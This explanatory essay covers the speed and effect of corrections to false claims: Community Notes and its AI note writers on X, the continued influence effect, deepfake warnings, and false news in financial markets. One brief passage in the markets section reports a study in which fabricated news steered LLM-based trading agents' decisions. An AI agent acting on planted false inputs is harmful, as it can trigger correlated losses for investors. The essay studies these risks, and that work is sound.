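| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | Post to first helpful note | 15.3 | 65.7 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | Writing of note to helpful status | 6.2 | 21.7 |
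| de la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024 – March 2025 | Post to visible note | 15.6 | not given |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to Aug 2025, health only | Post to first verdict | 17.6 | not given |
| Purnell, AI notes | Sept 2025 – March 2026 | Writing of note to first verdict | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| Purnell, human notes | Sept 2025 – March 2026 | Writing of note to first verdict | 6.3 | 20.4 |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from when they start measuring. Purnell measures from when somebody submits a note, which leaves out the time the post circulated without one. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured both ways and found a median of 15.3 hours from the post and 6.2 hours from the note. The studies that measure from the post all report medians between 14 and 19 hours.

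The means are much higher because a few notes arrive extremely late. If nine notes appear after 15 hours and a tenth after three weeks, the median is 15 hours but the mean is almost 64. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, about a quarter of the posts were more than 36 hours old when the note appeared. The median better describes a typical note, because the mean mostly reflects notes on old posts that few people still see. Renault and colleagues report a mean only slightly above their median, probably because they followed tweets for 36 hours and so missed most of the very late notes.

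Sample selection also affects the measured delay. The four groups in the study by Slaughter and colleagues imply a median of about 23 hours, compared with 14.3 hours in the French study, which used data from the same year. Slaughter's team needed at least an hour of data on each post before its note appeared, which excluded the fastest notes and may explain part of the difference. The change from 14.3 hours in 2023 to 15.6 in 2024–25 is more consistent with no change in speed than with the slowdown that de la Fuente and colleagues tentatively infer, because the gap is small and the samples differ.

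*More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025), an AFP news report, describes a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas in which the average time for a note to go live fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. If that time was counted from when someone wrote the note, an average of 14 days is almost impossible, because a note's status locks after two weeks. Nearly every note would have had to go live just before the lock.

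The study may have measured the time until a note's status locked. That would be about 14 days for any recent note, but far longer for notes from 2022, because X introduced the lock in January 2023 and applied it retroactively. Alternatively, the study may have measured from when the post was published, and a few notes on very old posts could have raised the average. Both explanations are guesses, but either way 14 days is a poor estimate of how long readers typically wait.

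All of these figures leave out notes that never appear. Renault and colleagues estimate that 11.3% of notes become visible, and Chuai and colleagues estimate 10.1%. Counts in the paper by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues imply that about 10.5% of posts with a proposed note ever had a visible one. The other posts have no delay to measure, and the median delay across all posts with a proposed note would be infinite.

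This is partly how the system should work, since many proposed notes are poor and many of the posts express opinions, but good notes also fail to appear. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes on the 2024 American election and judged 11 of them to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. Only two of those 11 had appeared. The sample is tiny and the researchers relied on their own judgment, but the result fits the system's design, because a note needs agreement from people with opposing views, and they rarely agree about an election. The delay figures therefore mainly describe corrections that are easier to agree on.

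### AI writers in 2026

AI programs now write about half of the notes that appear on X. X allowed the first AI writer in September 2025, and Purnell counted 93 AI notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the online publication Indicator. In June, the Community Writer, a program built by the Community Notes team, wrote 52% by itself. According to Miller and colleagues, it uses versions of Grok, the company's language model, to research a post and draft a note, and further models to reject weak drafts. Human contributors still provide all the ratings that determine whether a note appears.

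Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day, counting both AI and human notes, was 86% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. The AI notes seem to have mostly added to the human ones, because Purnell found that human output stayed fairly stable up to March. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. AI writers have therefore improved coverage, especially compared with early 2025, when Chopra reported that the share of English notes reaching the public had fallen to 4.9%.

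Whether AI writers have also made corrections faster depends on how early they find a post. They find posts only in feeds that X supplies, which vary in size. A post enters the largest feed once at least one user has shown doubt about it, for example by asking Grok whether it is true. That feed receives about 24,000 posts a day. The median post is 185 minutes old when it enters, though a tenth enter within nine minutes of being posted. A post needs requests from several users to enter the smallest feed, where the median age at entry is about ten hours.

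An AI writer that uses only the small feed is therefore likely to be slow, however quickly it can write. In June, 64% of the AI notes from writers other than the Community Writer were on posts from that feed. Miller and colleagues also cite an earlier field test by the academic researchers Li and Bakker, in which an AI writer was slower than human writers. Even the widest feed included only 73% of the posts on which human contributors had written helpful notes, so an AI writer using it could not have written about the rest.

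The Community Writer used the widest feed. It submitted the first note on 60% of the posts for which both it and some other writer, human or AI, proposed one. This is good evidence that it is often faster than other writers, but it doesn't show how much time readers gain. Its notes made up 52% of helpful notes and received 55% of the views of helpful notes, a difference Miller and colleagues attribute to speed. Another possible reason is that the program selects posts likely to attract enough ratings, and such posts tend to have large audiences.

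### Whether human rating is now the bottleneck

Once submitted, AI-written notes wait about as long for a verdict as human-written ones. In Purnell's data, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A verdict came in under two hours for 12.7% of AI notes and 16.3% of human notes. During the seven months of the study, the median wait fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 for both kinds of note.

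Neither Purnell nor Miller and colleagues report the full delay from a post to its visible note, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If a post enters the widest feed after 185 minutes, the note appears after a little over nine hours if rating takes six hours, or about eight if rating takes five, plus the time to write the note in both cases. Either delay would be an improvement on the 15 hours or so of earlier years, but the note would still appear after the typical post had received more than half of its reposts.

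This estimate could be too high or too low because it adds medians from different periods, most posts in the feed never receive a note, and Purnell's verdicts include rejections as well as approvals. Popular posts might also attract ratings much faster than average. But if the estimate is roughly right, rating now accounts for about two-thirds of the delay on posts that AI writers find early, up from about 40% in the data from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues.

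The design of the system also suggests that ratings are scarce. X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit and raises the limit with the writer's success rate. A writer with a 10% rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500. The Community Writer deletes its own notes when they seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June, 54% of all notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing, however good they were.

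X had the same difficulty with collaborative notes, an experimental format it introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes and then revises them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of them. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study of reposts. Revision improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Those that received a verdict also took longer to get it.

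De and colleagues consider a lack of ratings the main obstacle. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one, and most people who rated the first version never rated the second. The posts may also have been harder to correct, since 76.5% had no other note.

More raters would solve only part of the problem, because disagreement also blocks many notes. Of the 22,499 AI notes without a verdict in Purnell's study, 7,040 had too few ratings. X's software had held back the others, more than two-thirds of the total, because their support came mainly from one side. More ratings from the same kind of people would not release them. Purnell estimates that getting through all 7,040 neglected notes would roughly double the number of visible AI notes. This is probably optimistic, as it assumes the neglected notes are as good as those raters chose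 to evaluate.

X could publish notes sooner by requiring fewer ratings or by letting AI programs rate notes too. The second option would abandon the principle that users decide which notes appear, and either could let through more unnecessary notes. In 50.6% of cases where raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, they said the post did not need a note. In some of Purnell's examples, the AI writer had fact-checked a joke. The ratings help keep such notes from appearing, so X has to weigh publishing notes faster against publishing more unnecessary ones.

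Even if corrections were rated instantly, about three hours would still pass before the median post entered the widest feed. AI writers could shorten this delay only by examining posts that no user has questioned yet, and many more of those posts would need no correction. A typical post has probably received about a third of its reposts by the time it is three hours old.

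## What false beliefs leave behind after correction

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. The standard experiment on it dates from the 1980s and uses an invented warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short reports, one of which mentions cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire started. A later report says the closet was empty. Most participants remember the correction if asked about it, but many still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke or why the fire spread so quickly.

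*Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation and party loyalty, reports that indirect questions like these often reveal more reliance on a false claim than asking people whether they believe it. A common explanation is that the correction removes part of the story without replacing it. The fire must have had some cause, and the paint is the only one people have been given. They rely on the paint much less if the correction also supplies another cause, such as arson. Some false claims are therefore easier to correct than others. Saying that a bridge is still standing leaves nothing to explain, but saying that a politician was not the driver in a hit-and-run leaves open who was.

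On average, false information has a small effect on people's beliefs after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = –.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the influence entirely. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read a false claim and its correction will hold a more mistaken view than a randomly chosen person who saw neither about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if corrections worked perfectly. The remaining effect is only just statistically significant (p = .045).

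Corrections in these studies were less effective when time had passed since the claim, when people had already encountered the claim several times, or when the claim came from a credible source. They were more effective when they were coherent and when the source of the misinformation delivered them, which is rarely possible with a hoax.

### Corrections before, during and after a claim

Even if delay weakens corrections, correcting a claim after people read it can work better than correcting it beforehand. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found this in two experiments reported in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. The 2,683 participants read 36 headlines from social media, half true and half fabricated, and rated the accuracy of each. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, some saw it just after they had read and rated the headline,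 and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines a week later |
| --- | --- |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more (first experiment), 5.7% fewer (second) |
| Alongside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

The percentages are relative to the control group. If people without tags misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw the tags afterwards would misjudge about 9, and people who saw them alongside the headlines would misjudge about 11.

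Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after a headline works like feedback on a test. The reader has just committed to an answer, and learning that it was wrong (or a lucky guess) makes the tag easier to remember. A reader who sees "false" first may skip the headline and never store it as false. False beliefs seem more likely to persist because people store both the claim and the correction, and the correction fades, than because people refuse to give up beliefs they have already formed. If refusal were the main reason, a tag shown first should have worked best, because there would have been no belief to give up.

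The advantage of late tags over simultaneous ones is smaller for false headlines alone. Late tags lowered belief in them by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and simultaneous tags by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall advantage came from true headlines, which people trusted more after late confirmation. Tags shown before the headlines did not significantly reduce belief in false ones.

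The corrections shown after a headline in this experiment came seconds later, while a typical Community Note has taken about 15 hours to appear. Brashier and colleagues think a longer gap might help, since delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but they did not test one, and the pooled results from Walter and Tukachinsky suggest that delay makes corrections less effective. These findings are compatible if corrections work best shortly after reading. The experiment also made everyone judge each headline, whereas someone scrolling past a post may form no opinion for a later tag to correct.

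The effect of a late correction can fade. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled research on the "sleeper effect", in which a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. Persuasion rose more when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message, although a larger rise does not necessarily mean a higher final level of belief. In the experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the effect of a correction depended largely on whether people later recognised that they had seen one. When they did not, and the correction had given only the true details, they rated the false headline as more believable than they had at the start. Corrections that repeated the false detail and labelled it false lowered belief at first, even in people who later failed to recognise them, but belief then gradually rose again.

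A memorable correction does not help people who acted before they saw it. A "false" tag shown before a headline could stop a reader from selling shares that day, even if the reader forgets the tag within a week. Readers do better on the memory test when the tag comes after the headline, which helps those who will face a decision later but is too late for anyone who has already sold.

### Attitudes that outlast belief

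Someone can accept a correction completely and still think less of the person it cleared. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found this in three experiments with negative claims about politicians. The claims continued to affect attitudes even when the correction came immediately, so faster fact-checking would not have removed the effect.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), distinguishes two ways this can happen. An affective echo is largely unconscious and occurs because the accusation makes a stronger impression than the correction. A cognitive echo involves deliberate reasoning, as when someone accepts that a candidate did not take a particular bribe but thinks the story's existence makes other bad stories about the candidate more likely to be true. Affective echoes appeared across party lines, while cognitive ones were more likely when the claim fitted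 a person's existing political views. A cognitive echo is not obviously irrational, because a false accusation is weak evidence of wrongdoing if such accusations are more common against people who have done something wrong. But a fabricator can exploit that reasoning by inventing accusations against anyone.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tried to measure how long the damage from a refuted accusation lasts. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For some candidates, the first post accused them of misconduct and the second refuted the accusation. For others, both posts were innocuous. Participants rated the falsely accused candidates about half a standard deviation lower than the others. After 20 to 30 minutes the effect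 was roughly half as large, and in the second experiment it had not shrunk measurably further after two days. Participants were also less likely to choose the falsely accused candidates in a mock vote.

Forgetting the refutation does not seem to explain the lower ratings. They persisted when Cohen and colleagues looked only at candidates whose posts participants could identify correctly in a memory test, although the results for the mock votes were less clear. People who said they rely on intuition, younger people, and those who knew less about digital media were more affected. Political orientation made no difference.

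These candidates existed only as a short biography and two posts, so the accusation was a large part of what participants knew about them. A false accusation may do less lasting harm to a familiar politician. Other laboratory work has found that a retraction can fully undo the damage from an accusation against a fictional person, and Cohen and colleagues cite one set of studies with signs of overcorrection. In three experiments by Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, discrediting positive information about a politician made people think worse of the politician, a "punishment effect". In principle, a false story could therefore hurt its subject whether it was flattering or damaging.

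### Fake videos and damaged reputations

Reading a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm from fake scandal videos, and in some cases eliminated it, in an experiment reported by Dan (2025) in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*. The 2,085 participants saw fabricated material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, and crude edits did as much harm as AI-made deepfakes. Text-only fakes did not cause substantial damage.

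*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a second large experiment, in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed deepfakes to more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. One video appeared to show the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and another Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did almost nothing to repair the politicians' reputations.

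The results may differ because most of Hameleers's viewers already doubted the videos. If the damage did not depend on belief, a fact-check that reduced belief could undo little of it. A fake bribe or affair probably hurts a politician mainly when people think it happened. This is a guess, and the experiments also differed in other ways.

The harm in the American and Dutch experiment also faded on its own. It had largely gone by the last survey, about five days after the first, though politicians' own supporters had reacted most strongly at first. That is reassuring if the next vote is months away, but not if it is the next day. In a real campaign, people might also see the video again, and a second viewing increased the harm among the Americans.

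Video's advantage over text is less certain than Dan's results suggest. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) described an Irish experiment in which an undergraduate with no special training made fakes of two politicians. An audio fake of Simon Harris reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 31%, and a video made with a paid service reduced it by 23%. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions, and the deepfakes were not consistently more harmful than the same stories in plain text. *Beyond Credibility* compared a deepfake, a crude edit and a genuine video shown in a false context, all with the same false message. Viewers found the deepfake hard to believe, but it still harmed their view of the politician.

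### Warnings given in advance

Even a warning shown before a fake video leaves part of the video's influence intact. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official apparently confess to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from –3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Before watching, some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession. The second experiment also included a real video of an actor giving the same confession.

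| Video and warning (second experiment) | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession covered by noise | –0.29 | 10.4% |

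Compared with the control group, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific warning. The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. Some people did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used the video as a reason to think the official guilty.

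The setting may have encouraged this, absurd as it sounds. The official was a character in a story, and participants had almost no information about him besides the video. They might have treated the confession as part of the plot, as film viewers accept that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

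Larger experiments have since found a similar pattern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two, with 1,250 participants each. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Some participants first read that the video had been flagged and that its content was "likely to be false", but they still rated the politician as more guilty than people who never saw the video. Telling participants that the witness had fraud convictions did not make the warning work better. Together, the two measures removed only about half of the effect of an unflagged video with a respectable witness. Part of the remaining suspicion could be reasonable, since "likely to be false" leaves some chance that the accusation is true. Spearing and colleagues also point out that the warning left the crime without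 a culprit, the same kind of gap as in the warehouse fire.

Advance warnings seem to do more when they contain information. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, compared two messages about election fraud before the 2022 American midterms. One reported that Republican judges and officials had rejected Donald Trump's claims about 2020. The other, a "prebunking" message, warned of false claims to come and explained how officials keep elections secure. The share of people who said Joe Biden was the rightful winner rose from 71.8% to 76.1% with the first message and to 75.4% with the second. Some effects of prebunking were still detectable in December, while the effects of the Republican statements mostly were not. But this is weak evidence that prebunking lasts longer, because the later estimates did not differ measurably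 from the original ones for either message.

A follow-up experiment compared the security information with and without the warning about false claims. Adding the warning did not measurably change the information's effect on beliefs about how common fraud was, although it helped people tell true statements about fraud from false ones. The content of the information may explain why prebunking worked here while Brashier's advance tags did not. An account of how officials check ballots can help people judge later claims, whereas a one-word tag gives them only the word to remember. But prebunking requires someone to foresee the subject. Election officials can expect fraud rumours every cycle, while Network Rail could not have prepared the public for a fake picture of one particular bridge.

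Warnings and corrections can also be wrong, so publishing a correction before checking it properly can leave people with a new false belief. The false warning in the Clark and Lewandowsky experiment made people less willing to accept a genuine confession. Marquart found in a panel experiment with 788 participants that accusing an authentic video of being misinformation lowered its credibility for three days, even when the accusation came after a delay. In British, Italian and German experiments with 6,621 people in total, *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* found that corrections by ordinary users reduced belief in false news, but also in true news when users wrongly called it false.

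### Corrections outside the laboratory

Corrections can work even when a false claim continues to influence people. People who saw a correction usually believe the claim less than people who saw only the claim, but slightly more than people who saw neither. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 tests and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (r = .35). Backfire effects are rare. The rebound in people who no longer recognised a correction is an exception, but it comes from forgetting rather than defiance.

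Researchers still disagree about how to combine these results. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered critics of their meta-analysis, which pooled studies of debunking, belief updating and continued influence. These studies don't all make the same comparison, so a single average for whether corrections work is hard to interpret.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate, on balance, how well corrections work. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a much smaller effect on real-world misinformation (r = .14) than on claims that researchers had invented (r = .48). People have often heard a real rumour several times and may have political reasons to believe it, while they have no stake in a story about a fictional warehouse. Experiments also make sure that participants read the correction. Spearing and colleagues kept their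 warning on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, and noted that a label on a real platform may be subtle enough for users to miss. Few people who see a false claim online see its correction, so the average benefit across everyone exposed to the claim is far smaller than the benefit to those who read the correction.

A successful correction may not prepare people for the next false claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people discuss real and fabricated news with a chatbot over a month. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. With so few people and only four new items in each unaided test, the decline may be partly noise. Still, there was no sign that correcting one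 claim helped people spot another, which they would need to do to avoid acting on it before its correction arrived.

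## False news in financial markets

An investor who sells shares because of a false headline usually cannot reverse the sale when the truth comes out, even if the price recovers within minutes. Traders act on news almost as soon as it appears, and exchanges record the time of every trade, so researchers can measure how late a correction was with unusual precision.

### From headline to loss

Computers often trade before people do. Many investors use software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell, according to a report carried by Axios. Other traders and programs react to the price, buying because it is rising or selling because it is falling, sometimes without information about the cause.

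Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level, can make a fall much worse. Investors use them to limit their losses, but each sale pushes the price down further and can trigger the next order. An ordinary stop order also guarantees only that the shares will be sold, not at what price.

Suppose an investor owns 1,000 shares worth $12 each and has placed a stop order to sell them if the price falls to $10. A false report of bankruptcy appears, buyers withdraw, and the price drops from $10.50 to $5 in seconds. The order sells the shares at $5. The company then denies the report and the price returns to $11. The investor now has $5,000 instead of shares worth $11,000, and whoever bought them has gained $6,000. The investor may have lost this money without believing the report or even seeing it.

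AI agents that trade on their own could make such errors more common. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested agents built on language models in about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks and found that fabricated news often changed the agents' choices. If many agents read the same feeds, one false post could lead them all to make the same trade at once. The experiment measured decisions, not live trades, so it does not show how far real prices would move.

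### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

US share prices had been falling for days after President Trump announced tariffs on US trading partners. A Fox News interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide." Within two hours, this had become a headline stating that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

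The most detailed timelines are in Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), WTTW News' *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies.

| New York time | Event |
| --- | --- |
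| 8:30 | Hassett gives his answer on Fox News |
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads the headline on air |
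| 10:18 | The S&P 500 has gained $2.4 trillion since 10:08 |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a denial by the White House press secretary |
| By 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies the claim |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion since its peak |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its original alert |

Nobody in this chain seems to have had an independent source. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that the headline was not on the main news wires, but that it seemed reliable because the market had already risen 4.5%. CNBC's anchors were trying to explain the same rise. A CNBC employee who wrongly thought somebody had confirmed the report then put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters cited CNBC. People who bought on the rumour therefore made it look more credible to others.

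Published figures for the rise differ mainly because they start from different prices. The S&P 500 opened 4.7% below its previous close and peaked 3.4% above it, a rise of about 8.5% from the opening level. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) gives a rise of "over 7%", which presumably covers most of that range. But prices were already recovering before the headline spread, so the gain between 10:08 and 10:18 is a better estimate of the headline's effect. The companies in the index gained $2.4 trillion in those ten minutes, a rise of between 5% and 6% on a total value of somewhat over $40 trillion.

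Accounts also differ on when the denial came. Roberts put it an hour after the post, while an Associated Press (AP) story in NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* said that a government account rejected the claim after 20 minutes. Czopek's times are close to the AP's, with about 22 minutes between the first known post on X and CNBC's report of the denial.

According to Wealth Professional's figures, the price peaked at 10:18 and began to fall about a quarter of an hour before the first reported denial, so doubts about the source had probably already begun to spread. Reuters's withdrawal came nearly two hours after the false gain had disappeared, when it could only correct the record.

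The headline distorted a real answer, and there is no good evidence that anyone invented it deliberately. It was wrong when published, but on 9 April Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for all countries except China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day and closed about 4% above the peak caused by the false headline. Someone who bought at that peak on 7 April and held was therefore in profit two days later. This was luck, and it did not help anyone who had bought at the peak and sold after the denial.

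### United Airlines, September 2008

The false news about United Airlines was a genuine six-year-old story. United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and emerged in 2006. The South Florida Sun-Sentinel, a sister newspaper of the Chicago Tribune, still had an undated copy of a Tribune article about the filing on its website. Cohen (2008), writing for Google in *Update on United Airlines story*, explained that Google's crawler found a new link to the article late on Saturday 6 September, in the Sun-Sentinel's list of popular business stories. Google News then indexed the article as new.

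The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that this seems to have done no harm for about 33 hours. On Monday morning, an employee of an investment newsletter who was searching for recent bankruptcies found the article and posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use for prices and news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reconstructs the next two hours.

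The summary went out at about 10:53, when the shares stood at $11.85. They began to drop sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, which was 76% below Friday's close. Bloomberg's own news service ran a headline citing the article about three minutes later. Nasdaq, the exchange where the shares traded, halted trading at about 11:07. Bloomberg published United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 at about $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% for the day. (An AP report carried by ABC7 New York puts the first post at 10:43, but 10:53 fits the price movements better.)

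The denial came 23 minutes after the post and 16 minutes after the shares hit their lowest price. The shares had already recovered to around $8 by the time trading stopped, so some traders had apparently realised that something was wrong. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, which was a strong clue.

The shares could have closed lower for reasons unrelated to the false story, such as a fall in airline shares generally. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated what the price would have been without it. Let U be the return on United's shares over a short period, f the return on a risk-free investment, M the return on the S&P 500, A the return on an index of airline shares and O the return on crude oil. Their model is

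U − f = c + b₁(M − f) + b₂(A − f) + b₃(O − f) + error

They estimated the constant c and the three weights from 15-minute price data for the six months before the episode. They then put in the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil after 8 September, and added up the predicted returns, starting from Friday's closing price. This gives a counterfactual path for the share price, with a margin of error that widens over time.

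United's shares stayed more than two standard errors below this path until the end of the third trading session, counting 8 September as the first. They came within one standard error during the sixth session and reached the predicted level in the seventh. The gap averaged 19% over the remaining days of the first week and 0.3% from 16 to 24 September.

Carvalho and colleagues could not explain why the recovery took so long. The shares were not unusually hard to trade afterwards, and their price was not unusually volatile. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed a week after the false story, but adding a measure of the health of American banks to the model made little difference.

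The evidence that the effect lasted a week is reasonable but not conclusive. The model accounts for only about 40% of the movements in United's share price. Its typical error with daily data is about 6% a day, so the price could easily differ from the prediction by 10% after three sessions without any false news. A 19% gap is harder to attribute to chance, but the data cannot distinguish the effect of the false news from that of any other bad news about United that week.

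Shares of American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell that morning, by 26% to 32% at their lowest, and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. At the lowest prices, these four airlines and United had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value. Correcting the story about United did not immediately restore its competitors' share prices, even though the story did not mention them.

### Hoaxes, a hacked account and a wrong caption

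In August 2000 Mark Jakob committed fraud by sending out a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment. In it he claimed that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Jakob had sold borrowed Emulex shares that he would later have to buy back, so he stood to gain if the price fell. News organisations repeated the claims on 25 August, and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in 16 minutes, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. Nasdaq halted trading, and after the hoax came to light the shares closed at $105.75.

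The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at more than $240,000, or about 0.2% of the losses. Most of the rest presumably went to uninvolved people who had bought shares cheaply. So even if a court takes back everything a hoaxer gained, the victims may recover almost nothing.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 150 points, or about 1%, as Jones (2025) recalled in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*. The AP quickly disowned the post, and prices recovered within minutes.

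In the best-known market scare involving an AI-made picture, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023, helped by an account that imitated Bloomberg's name. The Dow fell by about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had recovered by 10:13. At 10:27 the local fire department denied that there had been an explosion. Traders had therefore stopped acting on the picture before the official correction, perhaps because a real explosion there would have produced many other reports within minutes.

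A false post from an official source moved the oil market in 2026. On 10 March, during the war with Iran, a post on US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's account said the US Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. The post disappeared within minutes. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Department of Energy said its staff had put the wrong caption on a video, so the error was apparently honest.

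Roytburg's *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (2026) reports that American crude oil fell by as much as 19% that day, and that a fund tied to oil futures lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. The post probably caused only part of the fall. Bloomberg Government's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reported that oil prices "extended declines" after it appeared, so they were already falling. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) gives a fall of 14% by 1:40 p.m., but measures it from the previous day's settlement price.

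| Case | Kind of false claim | Largest move | Correction window | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulex, 2000 | Fabricated press release | –59% in 16 minutes | At least 16 minutes | Same day, to above the price at which the fall began |
| United, 2008 | Old story taken for new | –76% | 23 minutes from the terminal post | Closed 11.2% down; about a week to reach the predicted price |
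| AP account, 2013 | Fabricated post from a hacked account | About –1% in the Dow | A few minutes | Within minutes |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Fabricated image | About –0.2% in the Dow | At least 21 minutes | Before the official denial |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | Distorted quotation | +5% to 6% in the S&P 500 | About 22 minutes | Gain gone by 10:41 |
| Tanker post, 2026 | Wrongly captioned video | Up to –19% in US crude, partly from other causes | Deleted within minutes; denied the same afternoon | Partial after deletion |

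These cases became famous because prices moved a lot, so they overstate the effect of a typical false report. They also involve claims that somebody could disprove quickly, whereas accusations of accounting fraud can take far longer to disprove. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a study by Austin Moss and Betty Liu that found fake financial news has become more common. The study also discusses a false report about Farmland Partners, a real estate company whose shares fell by 39% in a day in July 2018. The report's author did not publicly admit that key allegations were wrong until 2021, nearly three years later.

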